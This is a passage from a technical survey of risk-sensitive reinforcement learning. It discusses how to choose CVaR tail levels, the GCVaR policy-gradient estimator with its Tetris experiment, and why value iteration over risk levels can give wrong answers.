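$$0.2\,e^{-v/32} = \alpha \quad\Longrightarrow\quad v = 32\ln\frac{0.2}{\alpha}$$

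An exponential distribution has no memory, so fees above v exceed it by 32 on average. The full result is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\text{fee}) = \begin{cases} 6.4/\alpha & \text{if } \alpha \ge 0.2 \\[4pt] 32\left(1 + \ln\dfrac{0.2}{\alpha}\right) & \text{if } \alpha < 0.2 \end{cases}$$

| Tail level α | CVaR of the fee | Better path if the detour costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | Short |
| 0.64 | 10.0 | Tie |
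| 0.5 | 12.8 | Long |
| 0.2 | 32.0 | Long |
| 0.05 | 76.4 | Long |
| 0.01 | 127.9 | Long |

The 10-point loss from the detour is an assumption, but the trained agents' results suggest a similar figure. Greenberg and colleagues' risk-neutral agent took the short path and had a mean return of 4 and a CVaR of −63 at α = 0.05. Their best risk-averse agent took the long path and had a mean of 2 and a CVaR of −7. Adding the average fee back to the short path's mean gives about 10.4 points before fees, so the detour loses about 8.4 points and the best policy changes at α = 0.76. At α = 0.05, the formula then gives the short path a CVaR of 10.4 − 76.4 = −66, close to the measured −63.

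The limit on deductions creates a third option. An agent that never reaches the target or meets the guard always scores −32. By the formula, this beats the short path once α is below about 0.14, even though the mean score is 36 points lower. Agents trained with standard CVaR did end up doing this, and never learned the long path. Mead and colleagues removed the limit, so an agent that wanders until the end of an episode loses about 160 points. This made their maze a harder test, because training was then more likely to settle on the short path.

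Other versions of the maze change the layout and the fee. In one used by Luo and colleagues, the fee is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 30, and the safe path takes 11 steps while the risky one takes 9. One of the mazes used by Mead and colleagues has the same fee, but the safe path takes 14 steps and the risky one 6. If the agent crosses the guarded square only once on the risky path, the best path changes at an α of about 0.97 in the first maze and 0.85 in the second.

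The long path is therefore optimal in all these mazes for any α up to 0.6. This makes the maze good for testing whether an algorithm can find a CVaR-optimal policy, but poor for testing whether the choice of α matters. If the original fee applied and the detour lost the agent 50 points, the optimal path would change from long to short at about α = 0.11. An agent with α = 0.05 should then take the long path, and one with α = 0.2 should take the short one.

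### Experiments that vary the level

In *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021) argue that users can't easily identify the right α. Their first test was a grid world in which the agent had to get past lava while wind blew it off course. They calculated values for a light wind from one direction, applied CVaR with α between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1, and then changed the wind. The α with the fewest failures was 0.5 in a stronger wind, 0.1 in one new wind direction and 0.9 in another.

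This result is weaker than it looks, because each failure rate came from only 100 episodes. In the hardest setting, the rates ranged from 34% to 49%, with an average of 44%. Ten samples of 100 episodes, all with a true failure rate of 44%, would typically show a gap of about 15 points between the lowest and highest rates, so chance could explain the whole difference.

Their experiments with simulated robots are more informative. Friction and body mass varied by up to 20% between episodes, and the agents used α = 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. For a four-legged robot, 0.25 gave the best final return of the three and 0.75 the worst. For a one-legged hopper, the order was reversed. Each result is an average of five training runs.

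Schubert and colleagues respond by letting α vary during the episode. Their method uses a neural network's prediction error u to measure how unfamiliar the current state is, and sets α = e^(−u), so the agent is more cautious in states it has rarely visited. This beat every fixed α by at least 14% on the four-legged robot and did about as well as a fixed α of 0.75 on the hopper. But α is no longer a fixed fraction of outcomes that the designer has decided to care about.

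*Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (2022) reports a similar search for a robot peg-insertion task. A level of 0.5 was the best of the four tested (0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), judged by average performance, worst-case performance and the amount of computation. Lower levels need less computation in this method because it calculates fewer gradients, but they can make the robot too conservative.

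These studies treat α as a setting to tune against some other measure, such as the failure rate or the average return. That is reasonable if the designer wants a robust policy and uses CVaR only to get one. But if α expresses how much the designer cares about bad outcomes, the designer can't use the scores at different levels to decide which level is right. CVaR never falls as α rises, so choosing the level with the highest CVaR would always allow α = 1, where CVaR equals the mean.

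The choice of α may also affect which algorithm scores best. *Diffusion Policies for Risk-Averse Behavior Modeling in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares three methods that learn from recorded data, at α = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15. The paper's own method, UDAC, scored highest at every level on five of six datasets. On the sixth, CODAC led UDAC by 620 to 602 at α = 0.05, and UDAC led by 732 to 687 at α = 0.1. Both gaps are small compared with the reported spread of the results, so they are at most weak evidence that the choice of α can change the ranking.

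### Levels in published experiments

Published values of alpha range from 0.01 to well above 0.2. The table also includes the nested-CVaR experiments in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which use 0.05 as the basic setting.

| Source | Task | Tail level α | Tail episodes per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg and colleagues | Guarded Maze | 0.05 | 20 of 400 |
| | Driving behind an erratic leader | 0.01 | 4 of 400 |
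| | Allocating computer servers | 0.01 | 4 of 400 |
| Luo and colleagues | Altered Guarded Maze | 0.1 | 5 of 50 |
| | Lunar Lander, a landing game | 0.1 | 3 of 30 |
| | Simulated robots | 0.2 | 3 of 15 or 6 of 30 |
| | Driving behind an erratic leader | 0.05 | 4 of 80 |
| Mead and colleagues | Betting game, grid maze, Lunar Lander | 0.2 | |
| | Road navigation, continuous maze | 0.05 | |
| Schubert and colleagues | Robots with varying friction and mass | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | |
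| *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* | Peg insertion | 0.25 to 1 | |
| *Diffusion Policies for Risk-Averse Behavior Modeling in Offline Reinforcement Learning* | Robot control from recorded data | 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 | |
| *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* | Small MDPs, nested CVaR | 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 | |

Researchers use different levels of α for related versions of the same task: 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 for the maze, 0.1 and 0.2 for Lunar Lander, and 0.01 and 0.05 for the driving game. Apart from the trade-off in the peg-insertion task, the main reason they give is custom, but it is unclear which levels are customary. Greenberg and colleagues write that α is often between 0.01 and 0.05, while Schubert and colleagues include 0.25 because it is common in the field.

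Mead and colleagues chose static CVaR partly because it is easy to interpret when setting a level of risk aversion. Its definition is easy to understand, since "the worst 5% of episodes" needs little explanation, but predicting which policy a given level will produce is much harder, as the casino game shows.

### What could justify a level

A designer can choose α by deciding how large a guaranteed loss the agent should accept to avoid a rare hazard. CVaR multiplies the hazard's probability by 1/α, so an agent with α = 0.05 will accept a guaranteed loss of up to 20 times the hazard's expected loss. A designer who considers that too much or too little has a reason to choose another α.

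Known hazard rates also help in choosing α. In Greenberg and colleagues' driving game, the leading car brakes hard with probability 0.002 at each of 20 decisions, so about 3.9% of episodes include an emergency stop. In their server task, demand peaks suddenly in about 1.4% of episodes. They use α = 0.01 for both tasks, which is below either rate, so even if the worst 1% of episodes all contained these events, other episodes with the same events would be left out.

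The best choice of alpha depends on what the agent can control. A server manager can prepare for a surge in demand but can't prevent one, so it makes sense to concentrate on episodes with a surge. But if a robot can make its own crashes less frequent, alpha should be above its current crash rate. Otherwise, if all crashes are equally bad, they fill the whole tail, and CVaR doesn't improve when the robot crashes slightly less often.

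The Basel rules set α at 0.025 for banks, but this level doesn't transfer easily to other tasks. It applies to changes in a portfolio's value over a set period, whereas the designer of a task often chooses how long an episode lasts. An episode of the driving game lasts 30 seconds, so an hour of driving contains 120 episodes. The worst 5% is six of them, and the worst 1% is about one. If each episode lasted an hour, the same α would refer to much rarer events.

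The number of sampled episodes also limits the choice of α. Where the table gives batch sizes, the tail contains between 3 and 20 episodes. The robot experiments, with batches of 15, would have had less than one tail episode at α = 0.05. Small batches are a reason to avoid levels that the data can't support, but they don't determine how much the worst outcomes matter. A designer who raises α to get more tail episodes also changes the criterion for the best policy.

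If a problem is small enough to solve exactly, the designer doesn't need to choose a single α in advance. The function that Bäuerle and Ott compute for the augmented state applies to every tail level, so the designer can also use it to find where the best policy changes. If every plausible α leads to the same policy, as in the Guarded Maze, the exact choice doesn't matter. If the best policy changes within the plausible range, the designer can compare the two policies' return distributions directly.

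## 2014 to 2015: the gradient estimator for CVaR

Many reinforcement learning tasks have too many states for exact methods, even before static CVaR adds an extra number to each state. A common alternative is the policy gradient. The algorithm uses sampled episodes to estimate how to change the policy's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, to improve the objective. It then moves them a small step in that direction and repeats. Policy gradient methods for the mean return were well established by 2014, when Tamar, Glassner and Mannor derived one for static CVaR in *Policy Gradients Beyond Expectations*. A revised version appeared in 2015 as *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*.

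### The policy gradient for the mean

Let θ stand for the policy's parameters and P_θ(τ) for the probability of an episode τ, meaning a complete sequence of states, actions and rewards. The mean return is the sum of P_θ(τ)R(τ) over all possible episodes, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta P_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

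The second step is the likelihood-ratio trick, which uses the identity ∇P = P ∇log P to turn a sum over all episodes into an average that can be estimated from sampled episodes.

The probability of an episode is a product of action probabilities, which depend on θ, and transition probabilities, which do not. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the transition terms drop out of the gradient:

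$$g(\tau) = \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau) = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here π_θ(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. Moving θ in the direction of the vector g(τ) makes the episode more likely. The algorithm averages R × g over a batch, so it doesn't need the transition probabilities.

It usually first subtracts a constant, called a baseline, from every return. The batch's average return is a common choice. The baseline reduces noise. The probabilities of all episodes add up to 1 for any θ, so g averages to zero and subtracting the baseline doesn't change the expected gradient.

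### Why the finance gradients did not carry over

Finance already had gradients for CVaR. Scaillet (2004), in *Nonparametric Estimation and Sensitivity Analysis of Expected Shortfall*, estimated how expected shortfall changes with the allocation of a portfolio. Hong and Liu (2009), in *Simulating Sensitivities of Conditional Value at Risk*, covered general losses, including the nonlinear ones that options produce. Turned round to suit returns, their formula is

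$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{dR}{d\theta}\ \Big|\ R \le \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R)\Big]$$

One of their examples is a portfolio with θ shares of a stock. If each share gains X over the year, then dR/dθ is X, and the formula averages the stock's gain over the portfolio's worst years. If the stock loses 3 per share on average in those years, a small increase in the holding lowers CVaR by 3 per extra share.

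Like the linear programme, the formula assumes that θ does not change the probability of any outcome. A policy's θ changes only those probabilities, so dR/dθ is zero for every episode and the formula gives a gradient of zero. Hong and Liu mention the likelihood-ratio method as a more widely applicable alternative, but add that its estimates often have high variance.

### Differentiating the tail average

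Tamar and colleagues began with a return that has a density f(r; θ) and lies between −b and b. With q(θ) for its VaR, CVaR is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{-b}^{q(\theta)} r\,f(r;\theta)\,dr$$

A change in θ has two effects on this integral. It changes the density inside the tail, and it moves the cutoff. For a single parameter, with ∂ for the derivative with respect to it, the result is

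$$\partial\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big(\int_{-b}^{q} r\,\partial f\,dr + q\,f(q)\,\partial q\Big)$$

The last term is awkward, because it contains the derivative of VaR and the density at the cutoff, and both are hard to estimate. But the tail always has probability α, so the integral of f up to q is constant, and its derivative must be zero:

$$\int_{-b}^{q} \partial f\,dr + f(q)\,\partial q = 0$$

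This gives f(q)∂q in terms of an integral over the tail. Substituting it removes both difficult quantities:

$$\partial\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{-b}^{q} (r - q)\,\partial f\,dr = \mathbb{E}\big[(R - q)\,\partial \log f(R;\theta)\ \big|\ R \le q\big]$$

The last step is the likelihood-ratio trick again. VaR now appears as a baseline that the algebra requires.

The reason is that the tail always has total probability α. If an outcome with return r in the tail becomes more likely by δ, it pushes the same amount of probability out of the tail at the cutoff, where the return is q. CVaR therefore changes by (r − q)δ/α. For example, the bold policy with ten equally likely returns has a VaR of 4 and a CVaR of −19.2 at α = 0.25. Moving one percentage point of probability from the best return, 20, to the worst, −40, should change CVaR by (−40 − 4) × 0.01/0.25 = −1.76, to −20.96,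 and direct calculation gives the same value.

In practice nobody knows the density of an agent's return, but g(τ) is easy to calculate. Tamar and colleagues therefore proved a version for whole episodes, which needs a multidimensional rule for differentiating integrals:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \mathbb{E}\big[(R - q)\,g(\tau)\ \big|\ R \le q\big]$$

*Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (Tamar, Chow and colleagues, 2015) gives a shorter proof using the adversary's version of CVaR. In this proof, the baseline q is the multiplier on the condition that the adversary's probabilities add up to 1, as the threshold y is in the linear programme. Rockafellar and Uryasev's threshold formula gives the same gradient. Because y is already at its best value, a small change in it has no first-order effect, so one can hold y fixed at q and differentiate only the probabilities.

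### The GCVaR algorithm

Tamar and colleagues called their estimator GCVaR. One update works as follows:

1. Run N episodes with the current policy, and record the return R_i and the vector g_i for each.
2. Sort the returns from worst to best.
3. Take the return in position αN, rounded up, as the estimated VaR, q̂.
4. Estimate the gradient from the episodes at or below q̂:

$$\hat{\nabla} = \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,R_i \le \hat{q}} (R_i - \hat{q})\,g_i$$

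5. Add a small multiple of this estimate to θ, and start again with new episodes.

Every return in the sum is at or below q̂, so no weight is positive. The algorithm therefore learns only by making bad episodes less likely. Other episodes become more likely only because the probabilities must add up to 1.

Suppose a batch has 20 episodes and α is 0.1. The tail then contains two episodes. Let their returns be −30 and −12, with −8 as the third-worst return in the batch. The second-worst return is q̂, so the weights are

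$$\frac{-30 - (-12)}{2} = -9 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{-12 - (-12)}{2} = 0$$

The other 18 episodes are outside the tail, so one episode supplies the whole gradient. The update makes every action in that episode less likely, including the sensible ones, because they all have the same weight of −9. If the two worst returns were equal, the gradient would be zero and the policy would not change.

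The zero weight comes partly from using the lowest possible quantile. The highest, −8, would give weights of −11 and −2, so both tail episodes would contribute to the estimate. The choice hardly matters with larger tails. A batch of 1,000 episodes at α = 0.05 has 50 tail episodes, and even with the lowest quantile, 49 of them have a non-zero weight if no returns tie.

### What happens without the baseline

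Without the right baseline, running the ordinary policy gradient on only the worst episodes doesn't estimate the gradient of CVaR, no matter how many episodes the batch contains. The table compares the weights for the same batch before and after adding 100 points to every return.

| Episode | Return | Weight with baseline | Weight without baseline | Without baseline, returns 100 higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
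| Worst | −30 | −9 | −15 | 35 |
| Second-worst | −12 | 0 | −6 | 44 |
| Other 18 | −8 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding 100 to every return raises the CVaR of every policy by 100, so it can't change which policy is best. GCVaR's weights also stay the same because of the baseline. Without it, the weights would become positive, and the update would make the two worst episodes in the batch more likely.

For the mean, a constant added to every return cancels out because g averages to zero over all episodes. It doesn't average to zero over the tail. An agent that improves typically makes its tail episodes less likely, so their g vectors point, on average, away from improvement. Any baseline b other than VaR leaves an error of

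$$(q - b)\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(\tau)\ \big|\ R \le q\big]$$

The batch's average return, the usual baseline when optimizing the mean, therefore also gives a wrong gradient here. By the same algebra as in the derivation, the error is a multiple of the gradient of VaR, added when the baseline is above q and subtracted when it is below.

Tamar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a normally distributed return that has mean θ and standard deviation 1, at α = 0.5. Raising θ by 1 shifts the whole distribution up by 1, so the true gradient is always 1. Without the baseline, the expected estimate is

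$$1 - \sqrt{2/\pi}\;\theta \approx 1 - 0.8\,\theta$$

The estimate has the wrong sign once θ exceeds about 1.25, and at θ = 5 it is about −3. The paper has a plus sign here, which would make the estimate fail at negative values of θ instead, but its conclusion that the error can be arbitrarily large is correct.

### Bias and discrete returns

GCVaR is slightly biased even with the baseline, because it estimates VaR from the same batch of episodes as the gradient. Tamar and colleagues proved that the estimate converges to the true gradient as the number of episodes N grows, and that the bias is at most of order N^(−1/2), so quadrupling N halves the bound.

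Most of the bound comes from the error in the cutoff. On average, the fraction of a batch that falls below the true VaR differs from α by no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{N}}$$

The share of sampled returns that fall below the true VaR has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points for 1,000 episodes at α = 0.05, but 6.7 points for 20 episodes at α = 0.1. Dividing this error by the density of returns at VaR converts it into an error in the estimated VaR, so the estimate is worst where returns near VaR are sparse. The proof of the bias bound uses the absolute size of the VaR error, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel, and the actual bias may shrink faster than the bound. Hong and Liu proved that the bias of their estimator, which has no baseline to estimate, shrinks faster than N^(−1/2).

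The bias also affects the guarantee for the full training procedure. Tamar and colleagues showed that repeated updates converge to a local optimum of CVaR under technical conditions, including that the batch size grows without limit. It can grow slowly. If the step size at update i is proportional to 1/i, a batch of (log i)⁴ episodes is enough, which is about 450 at the 100th update and 2,300 at the 1,000th. Programs normally keep the batch size fixed, as Tamar and colleagues did in their main experiment, so the theorem does not strictly cover them.

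The theory also assumes that returns vary continuously. In many tasks they don't, so Tamar and colleagues suggest adding a little smooth noise to the total reward. They didn't need it in their own experiment, even though the scores were whole numbers. *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* extends the formula to discrete returns, but states it as a conditional mean over returns strictly worse than VaR. The resulting gradient has the right direction but can be too large. In the ten-return example at α = 0.25, only 20% of the probability is strictly below the VaR of 4, so dividing by 0.2 instead of 0.25 overstates the gradient by a quarter.

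With discrete returns, CVaR also has kinks where the quantile is ambiguous. At α = 0.2 in the same example, making the worst return more likely lowers CVaR at the rate corresponding to q = −10, while making it less likely raises CVaR at the rate corresponding to q = 4, so no single gradient is correct there. A more serious problem is that learning can stall when many episodes share the same low return, which Greenberg and colleagues analysed in 2022.

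### Small tail levels and importance sampling

Tamar and colleagues warned that the estimate would have high variance when α is close to zero, because it averages over only about αN episodes. To reduce the variance, they used importance sampling, which draws episodes from a distribution where bad outcomes are more common and then weights each episode to correct for the change. An episode with probability P under the original task and P′ under the altered one gets a weight of P/P′. The estimate of VaR needs the same correction, so the algorithm adds up the weights from the worst return to the best until they reach αN.

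The difficulty is finding an altered task that produces bad episodes. Tamar and colleagues used an approximate value function V, which predicts the return from each state, to make transitions to poor states more likely:

$$p'(s' \mid s,a) \propto p(s' \mid s,a)\,e^{-\omega V(s')}$$

A larger ω shifts more probability to poor states. They chose ω by minimising an estimate of the variance on a preliminary sample.

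Suppose a step leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.99 and to one worth 0 with probability 0.01. With ω = 0.3, the altered task raises the probability of the bad transition to 0.17, about 17 times its original value. The correction is then 0.06 for each bad transition and 1.19 for each good one. An episode's weight is the product of the corrections for all its steps, so fifty good transitions in a row would multiply it by about 6,200. A few such episodes could dominate the estimate, so long episodes need a smaller ω.

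GCVaR has the advantage of needing only episodes, but the version with importance sampling needs a simulator whose transition probabilities the designer can change. It also needs the original probabilities to calculate the corrections. Tamar and colleagues argue that a simulator is often available anyway, though this is less likely to help with a physical robot.

### The Tetris experiment

Tamar and colleagues tested the method on Tetris. The standard board has 200 cells, which gives about 10⁶⁰ patterns of filled and empty cells, too many to store a value for each in a table. The team compared GCVaR at α = 0.05 with the ordinary policy gradient, which used the average return as its baseline.

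They changed the rules to make caution matter. A game lasted at most 1,000 steps, and clearing one, two, three or four lines at once scored 1, 4, 8 or 16 points. Four lines cleared together were worth four times as much as four cleared singly, so a player could take small, reliable gains or let the pile grow while waiting for a large one.

Both methods adjusted the weights of a fixed set of board features and sampled moves with probabilities that depended on the weighted features. Both started from the same policy, trained with several rounds of ordinary policy gradient, and ran until they roughly converged. GCVaR used batches of 1,000 games, so each gradient came from about 50 games.

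The CVaR policy ended with a higher CVaR and a lower mean score than the ordinary policy. It also had fewer very low scores over 10,000 games with each final policy. The two policies' weights differed most for wells, which are gaps in a column with filled cells on both sides, and the CVaR policy's weights discouraged them more strongly. A deep well can raise the score when a long piece fills it, but the pile gets higher in the meantime.

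A second test used α = 0.01 and batches of 200 games. The tail contained two games, so without importance sampling each update came from a single game, as with the batch of 20. Importance sampling made training converge more than twice as fast.

These results show that the estimator can train a policy on a large problem and that the policy is cautious in an understandable way. They are weaker evidence of how well it optimises CVaR, because the comparison method did not aim for CVaR and both methods started from ordinary training. The policies also received only the current board and piece, not the score so far. Tamar and colleagues acknowledge Bäuerle and Ott's result that the best policy may need the score so far, but report sensible behaviour without it. Their theory allows the policy to depend on the whole history, so a designer could add the score as an input. Without it, GCVaR looks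 for the best CVaR among policies that don't use the score.

### Why the method was easy to adopt

A program that already trains a policy on its mean return needs very few changes to use GCVaR. The two estimates are

$$\text{mean:}\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(R_i - \bar{R})\,g_i \qquad\qquad \text{CVaR:}\quad \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,R_i \le \hat{q}}(R_i - \hat{q})\,g_i$$

where R̄ is the batch's average return. The program has to sort the returns, find q̂ and replace the weights. The code that runs episodes, calculates g and updates the parameters can stay as it is. At α = 1 the second formula includes every episode and becomes an ordinary policy gradient with the best return in the batch as its baseline.

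GCVaR also makes few assumptions about the task or the policy. The transition probabilities drop out of g, so the agent can learn from experience without a model. The policy can be a neural network or any other function that gives action probabilities with well-behaved gradients. Tamar and colleagues describe earlier approaches as more restrictive. A 2012 method by Petrik and Subramanian handled large problems, but only if they were linearly controllable, which Tetris is not. A 2010 method by Morimura and colleagues estimated the whole return distribution from every state, which did not scale.

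*Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (Prashanth, 2014) optimises the average result subject to a limit on CVaR, using policy gradients for both. It estimates CVaR with Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, using either small batches or a running estimate. Prashanth and Fu later set out a general template for such problems, which adds the constraint's gradient to the objective's and adjusts the constraint's weight during training. In 2022, Greenberg and colleagues wrote that policy gradients were still the most popular way to optimise CVaR in reinforcement learning.

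Gradients of this kind existed for other risk objectives before CVaR. Vivek Borkar published one for exponential reward in 2001, and Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor published one for the mean and variance in 2012. Tamar and colleagues preferred CVaR to variance because variance is known to underestimate rare catastrophes.

*Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* extends policy gradients from CVaR to the whole class of coherent risk measures, including one that penalises only deviations on the bad side of the mean. In general, the algorithm has to solve a convex optimisation problem on each batch to find the adversary's worst-case probabilities. For CVaR the solution is known in advance, so sorting the returns is enough. The paper says that the choice of risk measure should depend on the distribution of costs and how much rare events matter, as well as on this kind of convenience.

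## 2015 to 2026: value iteration over risk levels and why it fails

Policy gradients can train large policies for CVaR, but they guarantee at most a local optimum. Bäuerle and Ott's exact method adds the remaining threshold to the state, whose range depends on the size of the rewards and the length of the task. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) replaced the threshold with a risk level, which is more convenient because it always lies between 0 and 1, and proposed an algorithm intended to find the best static CVaR. Other researchers built on it for eight years before Hau and colleagues showed that it can give the wrong answer, however finely it divides the range of risk levels.

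### Splitting the tail between the next states

The worst 5% of all episodes can include more or less than 5% of the episodes that pass through a given state. Suppose a state appears in 10% of all episodes but in 60% of the worst 5%. These worst episodes then make up 0.05 × 0.6 / 0.1 = 30% of the episodes through that state, so the relevant risk level there is 0.3.

In general, let the first step lead to state s with probability p_s, and let q_s be the share of the tail that passes through s. The CVaR of a fixed policy is then

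$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \min_{q}\ \sum_s q_s\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha q_s/p_s}(R \mid s), \qquad \sum_s q_s = 1,\quad 0 \le q_s \le \frac{p_s}{\alpha}$$

The shares q_s are the new probabilities that the adversary chooses in the dual form of CVaR. Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler proved this decomposition for fixed policies. Chow and colleagues turned it into a Bellman equation by letting the agent pick the best action at every state s and risk level y:

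$$V(s, y) = \max_a\ \min_q\ \sum_{s'} q_{s'}\Big[r + \gamma\,V\Big(s',\ \frac{y\,q_{s'}}{p_{s'}}\Big)\Big]$$

Here p is the vector of transition probabilities for action a, and each q_{s'} is at most p_{s'}/y. Value iteration solves the equation by repeatedly applying its right-hand side.

The method gives the right answer in the earlier coin-toss example, where the toss yields 10 or 0 and the agent then chooses between a sure 2 and a gamble on 12 or −6. At α = 0.5, the adversary can put the whole tail on the episodes with a toss of 0. The risk level after that toss becomes 1, so only the mean matters, and the agent takes the gamble, whose mean is 3. No other split gives a lower value, so the method returns 3, which is the best static CVaR.

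A risk level always lies between 0 and 1, so the same grid of levels suits every task. The method also seemed to need only one run, since V covers every risk level and a designer could expect to read the best policy for any α from the same table.

### A budget for errors in the model

Chow and colleagues also showed that maximising static CVaR protects against errors in the model of the task. Suppose an adversary can multiply the transition probabilities at each step by factors δ₁, δ₂ and so on, which may depend on everything that has happened so far. The new probabilities must still add up to 1, and the product of the factors along any episode can't exceed a budget of 1/α. The lowest mean return the adversary can force is then exactly the policy's CVaR:

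$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_\delta[R], \qquad \delta_1 \delta_2 \cdots \delta_T \le \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

The policy with the best CVaR is therefore also the one with the best mean against this adversary.

The risk level tracks the adversary's remaining budget. At α = 0.05, the adversary can initially make outcomes up to 20 times as likely. If it makes a bad transition five times as likely, the risk level after that transition rises from 0.05 to 0.25, leaving a factor of 4. Nested CVaR would reset this factor to 20 at every step.

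This guarantees that a policy's true mean return is at least its CVaR in the model, as long as the model's errors stay within the budget. For example, suppose an episode has 100 steps and no transition is more than 3% likelier than the model assumes. The product of the errors is then at most 1.03¹⁰⁰, or about 19.2, which is within the budget for α = 0.05. The guarantee doesn't cover failures to which the model gives zero probability, because the errors are multiplicative, and it bounds only the mean of the true return, not its tail.

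Together, the two results made a strong case for CVaR, because a designer could use one objective to guard against both bad luck and a faulty model, and could apparently optimise it with ordinary dynamic programming and one extra bounded variable. Hau and colleagues list the work that followed. In 2019, Chapman and colleagues used the method for safety analysis, Jin and colleagues used it for motion planning in automated vehicles, and Stanko and Macek published a faster version. In 2021, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes extended it to agents that are still learning which task they face.

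### The exchange that fails

For a fixed policy, the adversary chooses the split q after seeing the policy. The best static CVaR is therefore a maximum over policies of a minimum over splits. The Bellman equation reverses this order, because the agent chooses its action in each next state after the adversary has set the risk level there:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_q\ \sum_s q_s\,\mathrm{CVaR}^{\pi}_{\alpha q_s/p_s}(R \mid s)\ \ \le\ \ \min_q\ \sum_s q_s\,\max_a\ \mathrm{CVaR}^{a}_{\alpha q_s/p_s}(R \mid s)$$

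The right-hand side can never be lower, since choosing second is an advantage. Chow and colleagues assumed that the two sides are equal.

Hau and colleagues disproved this with an example that has only one decision. An episode starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 pays 10. In state 1, the agent chooses between a certain payoff of 0 and a gamble that pays −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The tail level is 0.5.

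There are two deterministic policies, and randomising between them can't help. With the sure 0, half of all episodes return 0 and half return 10, so CVaR is 0. With the gamble, the worst half consists of the 20% of episodes that return −50 and 30% that return 10:

$$\frac{0.2 \times (-50) + 0.3 \times 10}{0.5} = -14$$

The best static CVaR is therefore 0. The risk-level method gives 4. Because both starting states have probability 0.5, which is also α, the risk level in state 1 equals the share of the tail that the adversary assigns to it:

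| Share of the tail in state 1 | Value with the gamble | Value with the sure 0 | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 22 | 2 | 22 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Lowest value | −14 | 0 | 4 |

Against a fixed policy, the adversary can pick the worst row in that policy's column. Against the sure 0, it puts the whole tail in state 1. But the method assumes that the agent would respond to that split by switching to the gamble, which has a mean of 40, so the adversary chooses a share of 0.6 instead. A real agent can't respond, because no adversary sets a risk level during the episode. A finer grid doesn't help, because 4 is the exact solution to the problem in which the agent can respond.

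The error is also dangerous because the method reports a better tail than any policy can achieve. In this example, the gamble and the sure 0 are equally good in state 1 at a risk level of 0.6, so depending on how the program breaks the tie, it may return either the best policy or the one with a CVaR of −14.

Hau and colleagues suggest the mistake went unnoticed because the decomposition is correct for a fixed policy and fails only when the agent chooses actions by risk level. Chapman and colleagues had already hinted at the problem. Hau and colleagues thank Yinlam Chow, the first author of the 2015 work, for comments that inspired their paper.

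### Why thresholds are not affected

Bäuerle and Ott's method avoids the problem because it maximises over both policies and thresholds. It also shows where the extra 4 points come from.

With a threshold of 10, state 2 has no shortfall. In state 1, the sure 0 leaves a shortfall of 10, and the gamble leaves an average shortfall of 0.4 × 60 = 24. The lower of these is 10, so the threshold formula gives 10 − (0.5 × 10)/0.5 = 0. Getting 4 would require a shortfall of 6 in state 1, which neither action can achieve.

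The figure of 6 is a weighted average of the shortfalls at two other thresholds. With a threshold of 0, the sure 0 has no shortfall. With a threshold of 100, the gamble has an average shortfall of 0.4 × 150 = 60. Weighting the first by 0.9 and the second by 0.1 gives an average threshold of 10 and an average shortfall of 6. The risk-level method in effect lets the agent swap its threshold for such a mixture, as if the lowest shortfall were a convex function of the threshold. The two methods would agree if it were convex in every state, but it often isn't, because the best action changes with the threshold.

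### Fixed policies, VaR and EVaR

The decomposition still holds for evaluating a policy that doesn't depend on the risk level, and Hau and colleagues give a new proof of this. The equivalence with model errors also holds, because it applies to the CVaR of each policy separately and doesn't rely on the Bellman equation.

A similar decomposition works for VaR even when the agent is choosing its actions:

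$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_q\ \min_s\ \mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha q_s/p_s}(R \mid s)$$

We can check whether the return falls below some level with probability at most α by dividing α among the states and checking each state against its own share. VaR is the highest level for which some division works. Because this is a search for the best division rather than the worst, it can be combined with the search for the best policy without swapping a maximum and a minimum. When the quantile is ambiguous, Hau and colleagues use the upper end of the range. They also correct an earlier method by Li, Zhong and Brandeau that uses the lower end.

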